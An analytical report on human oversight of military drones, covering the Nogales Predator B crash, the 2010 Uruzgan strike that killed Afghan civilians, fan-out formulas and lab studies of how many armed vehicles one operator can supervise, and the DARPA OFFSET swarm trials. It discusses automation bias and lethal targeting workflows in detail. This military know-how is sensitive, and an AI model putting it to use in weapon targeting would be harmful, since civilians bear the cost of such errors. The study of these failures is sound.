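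The pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3 a.m., and his console froze shortly afterward. Under the checklist, there should have been a pilot in each seat, and he should have matched the second console's levers to the first's before transferring control. He told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. He transferred control at 03:32:57, and the fuel valve closed. Four seconds later an engine warning appeared on the second console. About two minutes after that, the station lost all data from the aircraft.

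The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), he was looking at the second console, whose main display did not show engine data because camera operators do not use it. The engine warning was on a lower screen, among other highlighted warnings that the software did not rank by urgency. An alarm sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the station thought it meant that a satellite link had been lost.

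The pilot wrongly concluded that the second console had frozen too. The Board found that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly. Instead, he and the technician deliberately cut the radio link. This was a sensible response to a frozen console, because the aircraft was programmed to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset route if it lost contact. But it could not climb with its engine stopped. To save its battery, it had already shut down the satellite link, which the automatic ignition needed. It glided down until hills or the horizon blocked the radio signal.

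The pilot's instructor then came in from a hangar across the ramp, looked at the levers and said they were in the wrong position. Customs had approved the pilot to fly only when an instructor was in the station. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator but only 27 on the Predator B. The earlier Predator's console has no equivalent of the condition lever, and his records showed no training in switching consoles.

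The Board gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence. That is fair but incomplete, because the design left the checklist as the only protection against a hazard that had already appeared. In 2004 the crew of a similar aircraft flown for the Coast Guard had stopped its engine in the same way, but restarted it. The station's log also recorded 16 console freezes in less than five months, so the need to switch consoles was foreseeable.

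The Board therefore began its recommendations with the equipment, asking Customs to have General Atomics prevent accidental engine shutdowns and rank the warnings by urgency. One proposed change would block a transfer of control unless the lever positions matched, but the Board could not assess it because Customs and General Atomics had not released the details.

For a short time the pilot had a working control that would have saved the aircraft, but he had no clear indication of what had gone wrong. A second trained person might have told him, as the instructor did when it was too late. This supports keeping more than one person in the station, though the technician was there throughout and misread the same alarm.

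### Uruzgan: more than three hours of video

On 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, to find a suspected Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted radio calls for fighters to gather. A gunship overhead had spotted vehicles driving towards the village in the dark. When the gunship ran low on fuel at 05:34, it left a Predator, whose crew was at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, to watch them. At 08:46 two helicopters destroyed three vehicles.

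The passengers were civilians from the Hazara ethnic group, which the Taliban had persecuted, and they were travelling together at night for safety. US investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages named 23. The elders' count included boys aged three and four, according to *Drones and the 'propensity to kinetic action'* (2012), an account by the campaign group Drone Wars UK that quotes the military inquiry at length.

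Major General Timothy McHale led the inquiry. Its 2,000 pages include interviews and a transcript of everything the Predator crew said to each other or over the radio. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, calls these documents the only public record of an armed drone's crew during a live operation.

The video went to many screens, but the screeners' judgements had to pass through several people to reach the ground commander at Khod. The screeners, at Hurlburt Field in Florida, typed messages to the mission intelligence coordinator in Nevada, who read them to the pilot. The pilot chose what to radio to the air controller at Khod, who told the ground commander. The table follows some of these judgements, using times and messages from Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a detailed reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory.

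| Afghan time | What people watching the video reported | What the pilot told the air controller |
|---|---|---|
| 05:36–05:38 | Screeners see one child, then two | "Two possible children", along with a possible rifle |
| 05:41 | The crew see a scuffle and do not consult the screeners | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 07:10 | Screeners judge that the vehicles are leaving, and soon add that they are too far away to be outflanking the troops | The screeners' judgement is not passed on |
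| After 07:30 | Screeners report 21 men of military age, no women and two possible children | The same, then "early teens", then only one adolescent |

The crew resisted reports of children from the start. The sensor operator swore at the first report, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The screeners later accepted the description of the children as adolescents, and then reported only one. When the pilot passed this on, the air controller replied that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

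The second disagreement was about where the vehicles were going. Shortly before seven, two fighter jets passed over the area and the vehicles turned west. They were still a threat if they were circling to attack from another side, but if they were leaving, the case for an immediate strike was weak. The lead screener, following them on a digital map, saw that they had passed every road they could have used to outflank the troops. The coordinator in Nevada dismissed her message, suggesting that the jets had frightened the people in them. The pilot told McHale's team that treating a possible flanking move as real was "the most conservative call" because it kept the soldiers safe. An officer on the team objected that to him a conservative call meant not firing.

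The distances should have settled the argument, because the map showed that the threat was receding even if no one in the video could be identified. At dawn the vehicles were six or seven kilometres from the nearest coalition troops, and about an hour later the pilot estimated eleven. Holder notes that they were 21 kilometres from the village when the helicopters struck.

#### More watchers, the same mistake

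The screeners were right about the children and the direction of travel, but they made an important mistake about weapons. Holder reports that the crew identified three rifles during the flight and that the screeners corroborated them. Nobody found a weapon in the wreckage. Both groups were watching the same video, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hurlburt had doubled the number of people in every position that morning, which gave the screeners more attention to spare but did not improve their view.

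Officers watching from higher headquarters contributed even less. The video played on a giant screen at the special-operations headquarters in Kandahar, where the night officer had been in his post for three weeks and had little training. He acknowledged the reports from Khod but did not question them or wake a senior officer. His replacement, who arrived at 07:35, saw that the vehicles were moving away and fetched a military lawyer to review the situation. But at 08:20 a colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, telephoned Kandahar, and the commander there understood him to want the vehicles attacked.

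The helicopter crews had the least information. They could not see the video, and they took off believing that troops were already in a fight. The ground commander had asked for aircraft only as a precaution, but the request became an emergency call as it passed between headquarters. McHale found that the Predator crew did not mention adolescents when handing over the target. In testimony that Drone Wars UK quotes, the helicopter pilots said that if they had known about the adolescents, they would have held fire until a higher command cleared the attack.

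Having more than three hours did not help the crew either, because people used the time to build on their first assumption. The commander of the Air Force wing that flew Predators had said, "Time is not our enemy. We own time." Gregory traces how the crew's vocabulary changed. "Individuals" and "guys" became "military-age males", the vehicles became a convoy, and a stop for dawn prayers became a sign that the passengers were Taliban. When the crew could see no rifles, they supposed that the men had hidden them or left them in the vehicles. Aboard Vincennes, one man's "F-14" label similarly shaped how everyone read the radar, but Captain Rogers had less than four minutes.

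#### What went wrong, according to whom

The inquiry put much of the blame on the Predator crew. In extracts published by Drone Wars UK, McHale wrote that the crew had a "propensity/bias for kinetic operations", meaning they leaned towards attack, and that their reports played down evidence against attacking. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) also faults the headquarters for failing to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. It credits the commander with patience for letting the situation develop for several hours, but says he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going.

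Holder thinks one crew's aggressiveness was only part of the problem. The rules of engagement required evidence of hostile intent, and in practice the crew looked for weapons, men of military age, and movement that looked tactical. Holder argues that they concentrated on meeting these criteria and never seriously considered that the passengers might not be insurgents. In his view, people who already want a strike will read ambiguous evidence in whatever way makes the strike permissible. He does not claim that the crew knowingly misdescribed civilians.

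McHale found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement, although he thought the strike went against the intent of an order to reduce civilian casualties. In another passage quoted by Drone Wars UK, he wrote that, with one exception on the ground, nobody involved had considered the men civilians at any time. Holder's explanation accounts for this shared belief, which the emphasis on the crew's aggression does not. If McHale was right, replacing the pilot might not have changed the outcome. Holder acknowledges that one incident cannot show how common the problem is, and comparable records of other strikes are not public.

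The soldiers' fears were also reasonable. They were in a hostile village, had heard fighters being called to attack, and had lost their gunship. Their Afghan partners told them that nobody drove there at night with lights on except to reinforce the Taliban. The soldiers in Khod knew that waiting risked a surprise attack, but they could not see the danger of firing too soon. The screeners could have pointed it out, but they had no direct line to the air controller and could not hear what the pilot was telling him.

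General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two others of lower rank. He ordered new training in identifying combatants and asked the Air Force for guidance on how to use drones. According to Gregory, the Army later warned in its own guidance that words such as "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent. More careful wording would not by itself give an analyst who disagrees with the crew a way to reach the person deciding whether to fire.

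### Too few crews

Operations that use so many people are hard to staff. *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that the Air Force had too few drone pilots and sensor operators to meet its own targets. Demand had grown sharply since 2001. The service was already flying 33 "combat lines", its unit for counting continuous drone operations, in 2008, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020).

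Fighter squadrons come home between deployments, but a drone squadron can fight from its home base all year. The Air Force wanted enough people by 2024 to give its drone crews regular breaks from combat, a policy called "combat-to-dwell". GAO found that the service was not tracking its overall progress towards this goal. The auditors held 14 focus groups at three bases and found that the training units were short of instructors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO*. The Air Force was paying bonuses to keep people, but it could not predict how many pilots would stay because the career was too new.

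GAO reported that shift work and intense operations were straining crews. The Nogales pilot had a ten-hour shift, from 7 p.m. to 5 a.m. He flew for the first two hours, spent six hours away from the controls, and took over again at 3 a.m. His console froze soon afterwards. The accident Board did not name fatigue among the causes, but the schedule put an inexperienced pilot alone at the controls at an hour when most people are least alert.

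Night work is a less convincing explanation for the Predator crew's conduct at Uruzgan. Nevada is twelve and a half hours behind Afghanistan in winter, so the crew watched the vehicles from about 5 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Nevada time. The night shift mattered at the headquarters in Kandahar. McHale found that the night staff there were significantly less experienced than the day shift in nearly every post, although the headquarters' own operations director called the hours from 2 to 6 a.m. the period of greatest risk. A remote crew can work through an Afghan night in its own daytime, but that helps little if the headquarters meant to check its judgement leaves less experienced staff on duty at night.

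### Sharing operators among aircraft

Letting fewer people handle more aircraft could address both idle pilots and unfilled posts. According to Sibley and colleagues, the Pentagon's wish to "invert the ratio" of operators to drones dates from a 2009 planning document. In the future system they describe, a group of operators would perform the same kind of task for several aircraft, each at a different stage of its flight, rather than stay with one aircraft for a whole mission. For example, one operator might watch four Reapers on their way to their patrol areas and hand each one to a full crew when it arrived.

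This would use people better on quiet flights, and it could even improve oversight if the Air Force put the saved hours toward more screeners or longer rest. The Navy researchers also cite studies in which teams with flexible roles handled unplanned events better but spent more time coordinating.

A quiet flight can become busy. At Uruzgan, a crew flying one aircraft needed all its attention for two vehicles and then three, and still lost track of what its own analysts were telling it. If the crew had been flying four aircraft, other operators would have had to take over three of them at short notice. Each would have needed to learn where the aircraft was, what it was doing and what the crew had concluded about the people below. A hurried briefing could easily pass on the terms "convoy" and "military-age males" but leave out the screeners' doubts.

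Transferring control can also go wrong. The Nogales pilot accidentally stopped the engine while moving control between two consoles in the same room, with one aircraft and no target. Pooling operators would make transfers routine, which should give people more practice but also more chances to make this kind of error. A design that blocks a transfer while the two consoles' controls are set differently would therefore matter more than it did when operators switched consoles only in an emergency.

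Sibley and colleagues cautioned that most supervisory-control experiments then available kept participants busy with six or seven tasks a minute, which produces plenty of performance data but does not resemble the hours an aircraft spends circling. Such experiments can help estimate how many vehicles a busy person can handle, but they reveal less about whether an operator who has watched an empty road for hours will notice an important message. The researchers said a simulation should be able to detect, for example, a tired operator who has not looked at the display panels for nine minutes while a message about a high-priority target sits unread in the chat.

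## Laboratory tests of how many vehicles one person can supervise

The busy experiments that the Navy researchers criticised tested how many vehicles one person can handle before performance suffers, which is a narrower purpose than imitating a patrol. Many of the experiments came from Mary Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so the findings are less independent of one another than the number of papers suggests.

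### The fan-out formula

The usual estimate of fan-out needs only two measurements, neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines NT as the average time an operator can ignore a robot before its expected performance falls below a set threshold. IT is the time the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation, decide what it should do and enter the instruction.

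Suppose a drone performs acceptably for 120 seconds on its own and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. During those 120 seconds she can attend to four other drones for 30 seconds each, and she gets back to the first just as it needs her again. She can therefore handle five:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 30 + 1 = 5

This works only if the drones need help one at a time and she notices each of them at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT), which a drone spends below standard before the operator attends to it. A drone may wait because she is busy with another one, or because she has not noticed that it needs her. In both cases the delay lowers the estimate as much as a longer interaction would. With 30 seconds of waiting, the operator can handle only three drones:

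fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 120 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 3

Cummings and Mitchell point out that even three is an upper limit, not a forecast. The formula assumes identical vehicles with independent tasks. Waiting time also grows as the operator takes on more vehicles, because the queues lengthen. A figure measured with four drones is therefore a poor guide to how the operator would manage with ten.

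A second calculation shows how quickly a queue can form. If ten drones each send the operator one decision to review every five minutes, she receives two requests a minute. At 20 seconds per review, she spends 40 seconds of every minute on reviews and keeps up. At 45 seconds per review, she receives 90 seconds of work every minute. After ten minutes she has dealt with 13 of the 20 requests, and a new one has to wait about five minutes. To stop the queue growing, she would have to cut each review to 30 seconds, however difficult the decision.

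Even in the 20-second case, the operator is busy for 40 seconds of every minute, or 67 per cent of the time. That is just below the 70 per cent level above which performance fell significantly in several studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Requests also tend to arrive in bunches, especially when several drones fly over the same enemy position.

Neither version of the formula accounts for whether the operator decides correctly. If she approves every proposal after a five-second glance, the first version gives her a fan-out of 25. Crandall and Cummings acknowledge that shorter interactions are not always more efficient, and they suggest also measuring how well the robot performs during the interaction. For a weapon, that measure would need to include the choice of target.

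### Twelve people with four drones each

Cummings and Mitchell used a simulated attack on enemy air defences to test the effect of waiting. Twelve participants, mostly officers or trainee officers, each supervised four drones. The drones flew preset routes to their targets, and the participants adjusted the plan when threats or deadlines changed. They also answered questions from a simulated commander. Each person trained for 90 to 120 minutes and then completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with thirteen.

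Three people used each of four versions of the console:

| Version | What the console did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each drone's schedule as a table of text |
| Passive | Showed the same schedule as a coloured timeline |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to relieve them |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

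When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting time, their estimate of how many drones one operator could supervise in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the console. The fall was smallest with the superactive console, which used management by exception. Software that did the firing shortened the queue, but participants still failed to notice when a drone needed a new plan.

Lost situation awareness caused 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one, far more than queues did. Typically, a participant forgot to arm and fire and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. In many of these cases the participant had time to act, so a longer veto period would not have helped.

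The active console's recommendations were meant to reduce the workload but unexpectedly gave operators another task. Resolving one conflict in the schedule sometimes created another, and participants became absorbed in perfecting the schedule. They lost track of the drones, and long queues built up late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were not effectively controlling their four drones.

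With only three participants per console, one unusually capable person could change a group's average considerably. The measure of lost awareness is also indirect. The experimenters recorded a loss when a drone had a problem and the operator was not working on any task, which they judged from mouse clicks and logged events. They could therefore have counted an operator who was thinking through a difficult decision as unaware of the problem.

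### From three drones to twelve missiles

Published estimates of how many vehicles one person can control vary widely, largely because researchers mean different things by "control". In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared studies by how much the software did. In every study, software kept the vehicle in stable flight. The table shows some of their results, with the level of automation as they judged it.

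| Vehicles | Navigation | Decisions about the mission | Most vehicles per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones with an autopilot | Software proposes, operator approves | Operator, without help | 2 |
| Combat drones under management by consent | Software proposes, operator approves | Software proposes, operator approves | 4 |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Software proposes, operator approves | Software offers options or one proposal | 5 |
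| Munitions that search a wide area | Automatic | Operator approves or can veto | 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Automatic | Software proposes, operator approves | 12 |

The Tomahawk result comes from experiments by Cummings and Guerlain with a version of the missile that an operator can redirect in flight. One person could manage up to twelve simulated missiles because the software did all the flying and navigation, and the operator only made decisions about the mission. The missiles were also fast and made one-way flights, so there was little time or fuel for closer supervision.

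Cummings, Bruni and colleagues write that the number of vehicles one person can supervise rises from four or five to between eight and twelve only when management by exception is introduced. The Tomahawk study in their own table does not fit this claim, because its operators still approved decisions about the mission. It differs from the studies with four or five drones in that the missiles navigated without any input. An armed force that wants more vehicles per operator can therefore gain a good deal by automating navigation, and does not have to begin by removing the approval of attacks.

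In most of the studies, an expert observer judged whether the operators' performance was acceptable, and none of these maximums is a measured breaking point. The vehicles were simulated and, in the drone and missile studies, all of one kind. A later model by Cummings and others, summarised in the review, predicted that the best number was two to four drones and that performance would fall significantly beyond about five. The model added up penalties for fuel use, missed targets and delays. The review mentions no penalty for attacking the wrong target, although human oversight is most needed to prevent that error.

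#### Experienced operators and live video

Porat and colleagues tested experienced military operators in a simulated control room, and their results depended heavily on the task. In one test, ten operators tracked a moving vehicle through a town, once with a single drone and once with a linked pair. They kept the target locked 42 per cent of the time with the pair and 31 per cent with the single drone. Operators often used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up, without being told to. A second drone can therefore improve what an operator sees, provided both cameras are pointed at the same thing.

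Adding a third video feed was too much for most operators when the tasks were different. The same ten operators had to guard a building, follow any suspicious vehicle that left it and scan a shoreline. Seven of them gave up before the end, even though each scenario lasted only four minutes and contained eight events that occurred one at a time.

The researchers then compared single operators with teams. In a test with two drones, one person watching a building missed about as many vehicles as a team of two and made fewer duplicate reports, which supports the military case for smaller crews. The team found the job calm to the point of boredom. With three drones, a team of three missed 1 per cent of vehicles leaving the building, while a single operator with extra software tools missed 3 per cent. But the team took 13 minutes to settle into the task, compared with three and a half for the single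 operator, and a quarter of the team's reports were duplicates. With four drones, some single operators stopped looking at one of them.

Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator should normally control two drones, or three on demand. They also argued that armed forces should ask how to divide the work among operators instead of seeking the highest possible ratio of drones to operators. A similar test with ground robots supports this, because switching between two kinds of work mattered more than the number of robots. A single person who both drove a robot and searched a fence for hazards took nine seconds to identify a hazard, compared with three when two people shared the work. An operator who only watched the cameras could follow five robots and identify hazards in four and a half seconds.

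### When operators approve bad advice

The research does not settle whether consent or exception is better. Simulator work by Heath Ruff and colleagues favoured consent. Their participants supervised up to four drones while searching for targets, and the experimenters varied the reliability of the software's advice. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, consent also produced the best ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the software was less reliable, trust fell as the number of drones grew, but it held up better when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

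The review also cites studies in which performance under management by consent dropped sharply when the workload was high. Approving every action keeps the operator informed but adds to her tasks. Management by exception improved the scheduling and execution of attacks in an earlier experiment by Cummings and Mitchell.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In the attack simulation that Cummings and Mitchell used, the software fired only if the drone was armed, over its assigned target and within the permitted time. A computer can check these conditions exactly, so a person adds little by confirming them, although participants were still responsible for judging whether an attack was appropriate. In Ruff's experiments, the software's advice could be poor, and requiring approval gave people a chance to catch mistakes. If so, management by exception suits steps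 that software can verify, and management by consent suits judgements it may get wrong, which usually include whether a vehicle is a legitimate target.

But requiring approval helps only if people examine what they approve. In laboratory work from 2004, Cummings found that people were likely to accept a computer's recommendations even when the system was unreliable. In an experiment by Robert Dunlap, which the 2007 review also summarises, combat drones proposed targets and routes, and the operator could accept the plan, reject it or submit another. Dunlap tested teams of four, six and eight drones. He reported that operators had fallen into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and at the higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that were not valid targets. His final design limited each operator to four drones.

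Approving every proposal without checking it is an understandable habit. If 19 of every 20 proposals are correct, an operator who approves them all is right 95 per cent of the time and has almost no queue. An operator who checks each one carefully may catch the wrong one, but the other drones wait while she does. The first operator will rank higher in an experiment scored on speed and the number of targets destroyed.

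Making the software less reliable would not help. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues note that people often disregard systems with poor or inconsistent reliability, even when the advice is good. They also report that performance still fell as workload rose when the automation was perfectly reliable.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Sibley and colleagues had asked for experiments closer to a quiet patrol, and Hart (2010) had already run one at MIT. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, 30 people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for and tracked targets largely by themselves. Participants identified what the vehicles found, approved attacks on hostile targets and reviewed new plans that the software offered every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

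Three participants at a time sat in a mock command centre, each with a separate mission. They had phones, magazines, snacks and a spare screen with internet access, and cameras recorded what they did. Each received $125, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card.

The mission required work for 1.87 per cent of the time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. Participants worked for 11.4 per cent, about 27 minutes, because they created extra searches and asked for extra plans. They worked about the same amount whether the software prompted them every 10 minutes or every 30. Hart took this as a sign that people want at least a moderate amount to do.

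They still spent 44 per cent of the session paying no attention to the console, 22 per cent looking at it while doing something else, such as eating or talking, and 34 per cent attending only to the task. Undivided attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. Bainbridge had warned that attention declines on displays where little happens, but her half-hour limit applied to detecting rare signals, whereas Hart measured where people were looking.

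Participants who paid more attention tended to score higher, but the relationship was only marginally significant. MIT News reported that the top performer concentrated for most of the session, while those with the next-highest scores did almost as well despite being distracted for nearly a third of it. In *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, the journal article on the experiment, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) concluded that people can manage distraction by switching their attention efficiently. The article also reports that reaction times to the system's prompts generally decreased over the four hours, which would mean that participants answered faster while watching the console less.

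In Hart's data, participants who worked more found and destroyed targets faster, but they answered the command centre's questions about the situation less accurately. Their vehicles also tracked targets less well, because each intervention delayed the software's own assignments. These correlations do not show that extra work reduced understanding, but they suggest that busy operators are not necessarily well informed.

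Gamers did worse at destroying hostile targets, and six of the eight best performers were not gamers. Six of the eight had military experience, compared with 43 per cent of all participants. The groups were small, so these figures are a weak basis for recruitment, but they are evidence against the idea that good gamers make good supervisors of quiet missions.

*Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) compared two four-hour sessions for each participant, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted much of the time but possibly unsuitable for those who could concentrate for long periods, so a console that gives everyone the same alerts may interrupt the operators who least need them.

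Distraction also did less harm in the MIT mission than it would on a real patrol. A button blinked when a new plan was ready, and the command centre sent messages requesting searches. When a participant went to the toilet, the experimenter paused the simulation and afterwards told them that nothing had happened. Participants could therefore look away and still respond in time. On a real patrol, an operator would probably get no prompt if the software mistook a civilian vehicle for a hostile one.

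### Displays for the eyes and the skin

A better display can increase the number of vehicles a person can monitor. When Porat and colleagues asked five operators to check the condition of five drones against a paper list, checking each drone took five minutes, and finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The researchers then showed all the drones' data at once and marked values outside the normal range. The time per drone fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds. When the researchers simplified the display further, with one status icon for each drone on a map, operators could supervise 15 to 17 drones.

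The researchers' last change was to add graphs of each reading over time. Operators could now find the cause of a fault in under five minutes in 95 per cent of cases, but they could supervise only ten drones because they spent more time investigating. The icons had allowed them to watch more drones partly by giving them less to investigate. A force that counts only drones per person would choose the icons, even though the graphs helped operators understand faults better.

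Operators can also receive information by touch. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and researchers at Cranfield University in England monitored a simulated self-driving car or a drone, one vehicle at a time, as up to three other vehicles converged on it. The participants saw the approaching vehicles on screens, felt vibrations indicating their direction while the screens were off, or had both.

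After each trial, participants rated how well they had understood the situation, how much attention they had available and how much the situation demanded. The researchers combined the ratings into a score for situation awareness:

| Vehicle | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | 21.28 | 23.69 | 25.45 |
| Drone | 15.98 | 21.52 | 21.52 |

Participants scored significantly higher overall in both conditions with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays. The drone was harder to monitor than the car because threats could come from above and below. A warning felt through the skin is attractive for an operator who is already watching several video feeds.

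The scores measure how aware people felt, which weakens the result. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which this kind of rating followed a person's confidence more closely than their actual knowledge. Participants did report the number, position and order of the approaching vehicles, but the study's main measures are the ratings, not the accuracy of those reports. On the part of the score that concerns understanding, the combination of vest and screens was significantly better than the screens alone, but the vest alone was not.

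The simulation also gave the vest the location of every threat. In combat, a vest could vibrate only for objects that the drone's sensors had detected and its software had recognised. It might direct an operator's attention to a threat sooner, but it would not vibrate when the software had missed one. Operators who came to rely on it could become more confident without getting better at catching the machine's errors.

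### What carries over to combat

The experiments are most useful for comparing ways of working. Different laboratories found that one person could handle more vehicles when software took over flying and navigation, and that performance fell when the tasks became more demanding. Those findings probably apply outside the laboratory, but the exact numbers are much less reliable because they depend on the vehicles, the display and what the experimenter counted as success.

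Some features of the experiments probably make their estimates too high. The vehicles were usually identical and their video links worked. Sessions lasted half an hour in the attack simulation and four hours in Hart's study, compared with the 8 to 12 hours that Hart gives for real drone missions. The participants were safe, and a mistake could lose them a prize but could not kill anyone. Danger might keep real operators more alert, but it can also narrow their attention, as happened to the crew of the Vincennes during the fight with the gunboats.

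Other features of the tests could make the estimates too low. Most participants at MIT had no more than a few hours of training, whereas a military crew can practise for months. Much of the software dates from before 2010, and newer systems may need less help with routes and schedules. Field trials have since put far more machines under one person, including more than a hundred robots under one commander in the OFFSET trials. But better navigation does not shorten the time a person needs to decide whether the people in a truck are soldiers.

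That decision is largely missing from the laboratory tasks. In an experiment by Crandall and Cummings, for example, participants sent simulated robots into a maze to collect as many objects as possible in eight minutes, after which the maze "blew up". In a real mission, the operator might have to identify each object from video, but the researchers replaced this step with finding a city on a map of the United States. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. This is a reasonable test of how people divide their attention, but each city has only one correct location, and a mistake has no lethal consequences.

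Hart's mission included hostile targets and weapons approval, which brings it closer to combat. Even so, it had at most two hostile targets in four hours, and the score depended on how many a participant destroyed and how quickly. An operator who held fire because she was unsure would have scored worse than one who attacked at once.

To measure judgement directly, experimenters would have to include wrong proposals and record how many the operators stop. Small samples make this especially difficult. Suppose the software is wrong once in 50 proposals, and each of twelve participants reviews 25. The experiment will produce about six errors. If participants catch three, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent. Experimenters could get more data by making the software wrong more often, but participants would then learn to distrust it. Operators in service,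 by contrast, may have learned from hundreds of correct proposals that checking is a waste of time.

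## The OFFSET trials: one commander and more than a hundred robots

From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that aimed to give a small infantry unit up to 250 drones and ground robots for operations in towns. The programme manager, Timothy Chung, did not want that many soldiers "running around with joysticks in their hands, heads down" (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). A training official at Fort Campbell estimated that scouting the test site would take more than a company of soldiers, but that one soldier could do it with a fully developed swarm.

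### The town and the swarm

The contractors Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that built a swarm. The last exercise took place in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, in a mock town with multi-storey buildings, street signs and power lines. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the two swarms had more than 300 machines in total.

The published research on workload concerns the Raytheon team. Its fleet had 44 ground robots and 139 small multi-rotor drones (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*), none of which cost more than about $3,900. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes before somebody had to change the battery, and their satellite positioning could be off by five metres.

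In the trials, which used no live weapons, the robots searched the town for printed square codes that a camera can read easily. Each code stood for something such as a doorway, a bomb, a civilian or an enemy fighter. Some codes also had a radio beacon that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a simulated medic revived it. Robots with the right simulated payload could neutralise a bomb or a fighter, though sometimes only if several arrived together.

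### From one command to five drones

OFFSET called the operator the swarm commander. At Fort Campbell, the Raytheon team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and worked in an upstairs room with no view of the robots. *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes the console, which shows a model of the town on a virtual table. The commander can turn or enlarge the model, or look at it from another side. Pointing at a robot shows its battery level, its current task and whether its data are up to date. Side panels list current tasks and the hazards found so far.

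The commander gives orders called tactics, which name a task and usually a place. The most common was to survey a building from outside. It works like this:

1. The commander points at a building and selects the tactic.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, picks the nearest free drones with suitable cameras: four that look forward, for the walls, and one that looks down, for the roof.
3. Each drone climbs to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and plans its own route. If another drone blocks its way, it hovers and plans again.
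4. At the building, the four forward-looking drones descend, sometimes to within five metres of the ground, and read any codes on the walls.
5. The drones report what they find, and icons appear on the commander's model of the town.
6. Each drone flies back to where it took off. It returns early if its battery runs low or a hazard neutralises it.

The commander has chosen the building and the moment, and software has chosen the rest. The commander can make some of those other choices too, by naming particular drones or drawing a search area. The commander can also delegate more, by loading a mission plan that the team wrote beforehand and starting each part with a single signal. On 16 November, one such plan started eight tactics, each for several robots, within seconds.

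Walker and colleagues argue that the fan-out model no longer applies when an operator treats the whole swarm as a single unit. The operator's workload then grows with the number of tactics. Operators may do better by waiting between orders, because a new order can disturb the swarm before it has settled into the last one.

In the field this held only part of the time. Walker and colleagues saw that single failures caused the operator considerable stress and took up a lot of attention. Late in a mission, when fewer robots were still working, the commander often had to deal with them one by one, so the older model applied again.

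### How hard the commanders worked

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied two commanders over twelve shifts. Eight shifts took place in the mock town. Because of rain, the other four took place in a hotel conference room and used only simulated robots.

The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how much and how loudly they spoke. A meter measured noise in the room. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload, which the researchers combined with a value for visual workload to produce a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds. They counted a score of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as too little to do.

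About 3 per cent of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range. Eight of the twelve shifts had at least one overload score, and the rate varied greatly between shifts. No score fell to the lower limit, so these shifts were unlike the nearly empty hours in Hart's experiment.

| Shift | Robots in the plan | Scores in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
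| 13 November | 74 physical, 20 simulated | 25 of 1,123 (2.2%) |
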